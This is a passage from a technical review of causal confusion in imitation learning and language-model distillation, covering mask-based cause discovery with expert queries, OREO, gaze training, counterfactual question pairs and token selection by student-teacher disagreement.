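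In such data, a change of approach follows the student's own steps, which was mostly not the case in the distilled chemistry student's training traces. But the method treats a student as having strayed when the teacher assigns its steps low probability. The results of Ma and of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is a poor test for errors in mathematics. Some of the recoveries may therefore be from steps that were unusual but correct, and the method would miss errors to which the teacher assigns high probability.

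Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the reverse case, where students continue from a teacher's text. They gave each student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it finish four times from each point. Over 1,000 solutions, a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. On the solutions the smallest student found hardest to continue, it succeeded 48.0% of the time and the largest succeeded 84.8%. The measure doesn't subtract what each student could solve without help, so the larger models may have scored higher partly because they are better at mathematics.

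They also used the reverse divergence to train students to match the teacher's probabilities on traces the teacher had written. On a competition benchmark, the smallest student gained 4.3 points, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 2.6, the 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost a point. A small student may therefore benefit from seeing the teacher's alternatives at each token even when the student doesn't write the text. This would fit the large effect of the divergence in the comparison by Tiwari and colleagues.

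## Finding the true causes by targeted queries and interventions

DAgger queries the expert about every state the learner reaches, but most of the answers reveal little about what the expert's actions depend on. De Haan and colleagues use far fewer queries by training a policy for every possible set of causes and asking the expert about states where these policies disagree.

### One network for every set of causes

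If an observation has $n$ features, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. Training a separate network for each set is impractical unless $n$ is small, so de Haan and colleagues train one network for all of them. For each training example they draw a random mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and multiply the features $X$ by it:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G])$$

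The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask hides a feature. The network also receives the mask, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. The loss is the ordinary cloning loss, averaged over random masks. After training, choosing a mask gives a policy that uses only the features that the mask keeps.

Take an invented driving task with three features: a pedestrian in the road, the dashboard brake light, and the windshield wipers. There are eight masks, and the policies might behave like this:

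| Features in use | Probability of braking for a pedestrian when the light is off (%) | Total reward on a test drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrian | 95 | 90 |
| Light | 5 | 10 |
| Wipers | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrian and light | 20 | 40 |
| Pedestrian and wipers | 95 | 84 |
| Light and wipers | 5 | 6 |
| All three | 20 | 34 |

De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to find the right mask. If an expert is available, the learner proceeds as follows:

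1. Run a random mixture of the policies and record the states it reaches.
2. In each state, measure how far the policies' predictions lie from their average, $D(X)=\mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X))\right]$.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states where $D$ is highest.
4. Score a sample of masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers.
5. Fit a linear formula to the scores, use it to decide which masks to try next, and finally pick the mask it rates highest.

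In the example, $D$ is 0.28 when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off. If the light is on, and every policy that uses the pedestrian or the light brakes with a probability of 95%, $D$ is only 0.17. So the learner asks the driver about the first state, and the driver brakes. If we score each mask by the log-probability its policy gave to braking, the linear formula gives the pedestrian a weight of +1.13, the light −1.82 and the wipers zero. This one answer is enough to keep the pedestrian and drop the light. To decide whether to keep the wipers, the learner needs another query, in a state where the policies with and without them disagree.

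The second way needs no expert. The learner picks a mask, drives with it for a whole episode and uses the total reward as the score. The formula is

$$\text{score}(G)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

and the best mask keeps every feature with a positive weight. Fitted to all eight rewards in the table, the weights are 48 for the pedestrian, −31 for the light and −4 for the wipers. Four drives can be enough, since the formula has only four unknowns. Using each feature alone and then all three together gives weights of 47, −33 and −23, which lead to the same choice. With 30 features there are over a billion masks but only 31 unknowns.

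This efficiency comes from assuming that a feature affects performance by the same amount whatever else the policy uses. That isn't quite true in the example, where a policy that uses the light loses 50 points if it can also see the pedestrian and only 10 to 14 if it can't. The formula averages these losses and still gets the sign right, but it could fail for a feature that helps some policies and hurts others.

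### What the method achieved

De Haan and colleagues tested this on the tasks to which they had added the expert's previous action. On MountainCar and Hopper, policies with masks chosen by reward scored nearly as well as policies trained without the added cue. Choosing the masks took tens of episodes, and the chosen masks kept the true causes and hid the previous action. GAIL, a method that trains a policy until its runs resemble the expert's, did as well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes.

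Expert queries closed only part of the gap, but they did better than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. However, these tasks suit the method well because the nuisance feature was a single number with its own place in the input.

In the Atari games, the learner first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Choosing masks by reward then removed the effect of the planted digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. To check the Pong result, the researchers replaced the numbers the method had marked as irrelevant with random ones and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable.

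Expert queries failed on all three games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. A policy could agree with the expert on nearly every queried frame and still miss the ball.

### When features don't come apart

Masking works only if causes and nuisance features are in different inputs. To test this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input mixed the two true causes with the previous action. The rotation lost no information, but hiding an input now removed part of a cause, and keeping it let in part of the previous action. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the rotated inputs and −140 with the original ones. After 30 episodes of choosing masks by reward, it was −145 with the rotated inputs and −137 with the original ones.

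Later researchers had trouble with this requirement. Wen and colleagues ran the method on their robots with hidden velocities, allowing 100 interactions. On Hopper it scored 145, about half of what plain cloning achieved, and on two other robots they couldn't run it because the observations had too many dimensions. They attribute this to the failure to learn separate features. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) does without separate features and searches over masks for the 153,600 numbers that an image network produces. This beat an ordinary cloned policy, but no search can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible masks. With every input switched on, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time, perhaps partly because it had little training in that condition.

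### Remedies that need no queries

Developers who already know the nuisance feature don't have to search for it. Wen and colleagues knew that their clones were copying the previous action, so they trained the policy to discard it. An encoder summarizes the observations as $e_t$, and the policy uses this summary to predict the next action $a_t$. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$, while the encoder learns to make that difficult.

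Consecutive actions are similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary $a_t$. Since this already gives the adversary whatever information the two actions share, the encoder only has to remove the information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not contain.

On Hopper this raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. DAgger with 100 expert queries reached 978. In a version with the adversary but without an additional limit on information, the reward more than doubled even though the error in predicting the expert's next action rose more than tenfold, so anyone choosing a policy by validation on recordings would have rejected the better one.

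*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo et al., 2021) introduces OREO, a method that works without knowing the nuisance feature. OREO sorts the regions of a game image into 512 types, which roughly correspond to objects such as paddles or the score. During training it hides all regions of randomly chosen types, so the policy can't depend too heavily on any one object. On 27 Atari games with a planted digit, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

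A few games account for much of that gain, since the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. Hiding random blocks regardless of objects gave an average of 91.7%, so more than half the improvement didn't depend on recognizing objects. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that OREO reduces but doesn't eliminate a policy's reliance on a nuisance feature. But the method can also help when no cue has been planted. In ordinary Pong, Park and colleagues found that a cloned policy relied on the scoreboard and did badly when they covered it, while a policy trained with the scoreboard covered played well either way.

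Where human players look can also hint at causes. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded players' eye movements and added a loss that pushes the network's activity toward the parts of the image the player watched. The trained policy needs no eye tracker. On 15 games with the planted digit, GABRIL beat plain cloning by an average of 27.1%, compared with 11.3% for OREO. Without the digit, both methods gained 13.0%.

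Gaze training didn't fully restore scores in some games. In Qbert, adding the digit lowered the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it only to 5,840. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that players can be distracted too, and that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

Pfrommer and colleagues intervene once, by setting the system's initial state at random. They then record the expert and test which starting variables are statistically related to the expert's later actions. If no starting variable is related to both an observed feature and those actions, they hide the feature. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a true cause. They tried the method on only two simple simulated systems.

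*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from querying the expert throughout, which is resource-intensive. Nobody has shown that a fix for one form transfers to another, so success on dashboard lights and planted digits is only weak evidence that similar methods would work on reasoning traces.

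### Counterparts for text

Setting the initial state is easy in text because developers choose the question. They can write pairs of questions that differ only in one fact that changes the answer. A student that relies only on what the questions share will give the same answer to both, so it can be right on at most one.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) builds such pairs to test models on logic puzzles made of sentences like "Every lark is a tern." A program changes the end of one sentence, leaves the others alone, and checks that the correct answer flips. It found a suitable change for 405 of 500 puzzles. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses the same idea to make training data. A language model rewrites a passage as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the student learns from both the original and the rewrite. SCOTT instead kept the question fixed and changed the rationale.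 Changing the question teaches the student to use the fact that changed, but doesn't force it to use the trace, because it could still go straight from the fact to the answer.

Another possibility is to rewrite each trace in several styles while keeping its inferences. This removes nuisance features, but it can lower a student's score if the student has nothing to use in their place. Consider again the invented student that can't detect errors and writes "Wait" mostly after long steps. Suppose developers rewrite each of the 1,000 steps in its training data in a long and a short version and keep the teacher's response to it. There are now 1,000 steps of each length, 200 of them wrong, and the teacher writes "Wait" after 22% of the steps at each length. Length no longer predicts the teacher's response, so the student stops relying on it. But the student still can't detect errors, and on the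 old problems it now flags 22% of them instead of 38%.

Chandra and colleagues paraphrased whole solutions, and Qian and colleagues compared repairs in different styles, but both were looking for the version that teaches best. Breaking the correlation between style and inference would require training one student model on the same inferences written in several styles.

Labels that mark each step as right or wrong would give the student the variable that its teacher's "Wait" depends on. They are most useful on steps the student wrote, because a student that learns to spot errors in its teacher's prose could still miss errors in its own. Similarly, the network that Sobol Mark and colleagues trained to count button presses did well only on the expert's recordings.

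Developers can also edit a prefix and let the teacher continue from it, which is the closest equivalent of an expert query. They could write four versions of one step: right and short, right and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. If the teacher writes "Wait" after about 90% of the wrong versions and 5% of the right ones, whatever their length, then the error is the cause, not the length. Training on all four continuations would also give the student examples in which error and length vary independently. Editing early in a response may be better, since *O²PD* (2026) finds the teacher's guidance more reliable there and trains on only the first 20% of the student's tokens.

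### Pruning distracting words

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, try to find the nuisance features of a text automatically. Their method, causal attention distillation, starts with questions that the teacher answers correctly and the student doesn't. It measures how sensitive each model's loss is to every token, then rescales each model's sensitivities to run from 0 to 1. A token is suspect if the student is much more sensitive to it than the teacher is, but it counts as confounding only if both models answer correctly once it is removed.

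The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the original text $X$ and on copies with one suspect span $A$ deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X\setminus A)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The deleted span can come from the question or from the earlier part of the response. These are average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

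| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | Pruned questions | Pruned questions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25.0 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.3 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 42.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

Pruning added 1.7 to 2.9 points to ordinary distillation, with similar gains on programming tests. Deleting the same number of random tokens lowered scores on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, so the choice of tokens mattered.

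Guo and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, more than 20%, from deleting suspect words without any training. But they measured it on questions the student had got wrong, where a change could only help. Without a comparison to random deletion on the same questions, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing distractions.

The deleted words also may not have been nuisance features. The method picks words whose removal leads to a correct answer, but removing a word can make a question easier for other reasons. The study also used ordinary benchmarks. A better test of causal confusion would add new distractions, as Fu and colleagues did with irrelevant numbers, and compare how much accuracy each student loses. Still, the study is a rare attempt to intervene on the text a student learns from, and the comparison with random deletion makes its modest gains more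 convincing.

### Choosing where to ask by disagreement

De Haan and colleagues' method uses disagreement among the learner's own policies, which the learner can measure before querying the expert. Many methods from 2026 instead select tokens by the disagreement between student and teacher, which can be measured only after the teacher has scored the text. These methods therefore mainly reduce the number of tokens the student trains on, and don't reduce the number of queries to the teacher in the same way.

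*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the size of the disagreement between student and teacher is a crude guide to how much the student can learn from it. If the student gives both "so" and "but" substantial probability and the teacher strongly prefers "but", the student can easily learn that preference. If the teacher prefers a word that the student considers almost impossible, the disagreement is larger but harder to learn from. The paper's method therefore multiplies the disagreement by the probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens, after putting both on a common scale. Training on the 5% of tokens with the highest product often matched or beat training on all of them.

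Wang, Lu and colleagues kept about 3% of tokens and measured how much closer the student came to the teacher on fixed prefixes. The gain was 0.047 with their method, 0.033 when they chose tokens by disagreement alone, and 0.021 when they chose at random. *Streaming On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that random choice did better than disagreement for accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, with students averaging 71.6% when trained on random positions and 66.7% when trained on the positions with the most disagreement. The results may differ partly because moving closer to the teacher's wording doesn't necessarily improve the student's answers.

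Other selection rules are meant to filter out disagreements of little value. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) keeps the 20% of positions with the most disagreement, provided that the teacher puts over 90% of its probability on six tokens. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) warns against relying on probability ratios. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.01% and the teacher gives it 0.0001%, the ratio is 100, although both probabilities are negligible.

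Choosing whole prompts by disagreement hasn't helped much either. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), students trained on 1,000 such prompts resembled their teacher about as closely as students trained on 1,000 random ones (a similarity of 0.845 for both). *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) selects for predictability instead. The teacher generates several versions of the next part of a trace, and the student keeps the one it predicts best. This makes the text easier to learn, but it may also exclude the examples that would contradict a bad cue.

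A closer equivalent of the original method would be to train a student with different parts of the prefix hidden, such as the reflection words or the layout. Developers could then query the teacher only where the student's predictions depend on what is hidden. Three such features would give eight versions to compare, as in the driving example.

### Entangled features and unreliable teachers

Text resembles the rotated MountainCar more than the original because its features are hard to separate. A long step usually contains more content than a short one, and deleting a "Wait" leaves the change of approach that followed it. Guo and colleagues found that deleting all suspect words at once hurt one of their student models, probably because the sentences no longer made sense. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes the same difficulty in on-policy distillation, where a teacher's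 disagreement with a student reflects differences in both expression and reasoning.

One answer is to name the features in advance. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026), the teacher labels each text with its final category and the values of several intermediate concepts, within a fixed budget of teacher tokens. That suits a small text classifier, but the relevant concepts are much harder to list for an open-ended proof. The features that Baek and Tegmark found inside distilled models could be another starting point, but there were 32,768 of them. Even the linear formula would have 32,769 unknowns, and fitting it without further assumptions would take at least that many runs.

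Asking the teacher which parts of the prefix mattered would take less work than expert queries, and its answers could be used much as gaze training uses where a player looked. But a language model's explanation of its reasons can be wrong. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests such explanations by changing one concept in a question, keeping the others fixed, and comparing the effect on the answer with the reasons the model gives. Expert queries avoid this problem because they record only what the teacher does after an edit.

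Targeted queries and interventions can still pass on the teacher's mistakes. If a professor's opinion in the question sways the teacher toward a wrong answer, as happened with the model that Macar and colleagues tested, an intervention will correctly identify the opinion as a cause of what the teacher writes. A student that follows the opinion isn't causally confused, because it has learned the true causes of the teacher's output, but it is wrong for the same reason as the teacher. Choosing features by reward could expose the fault if a checker scores the answers and some of the opinions are wrong.
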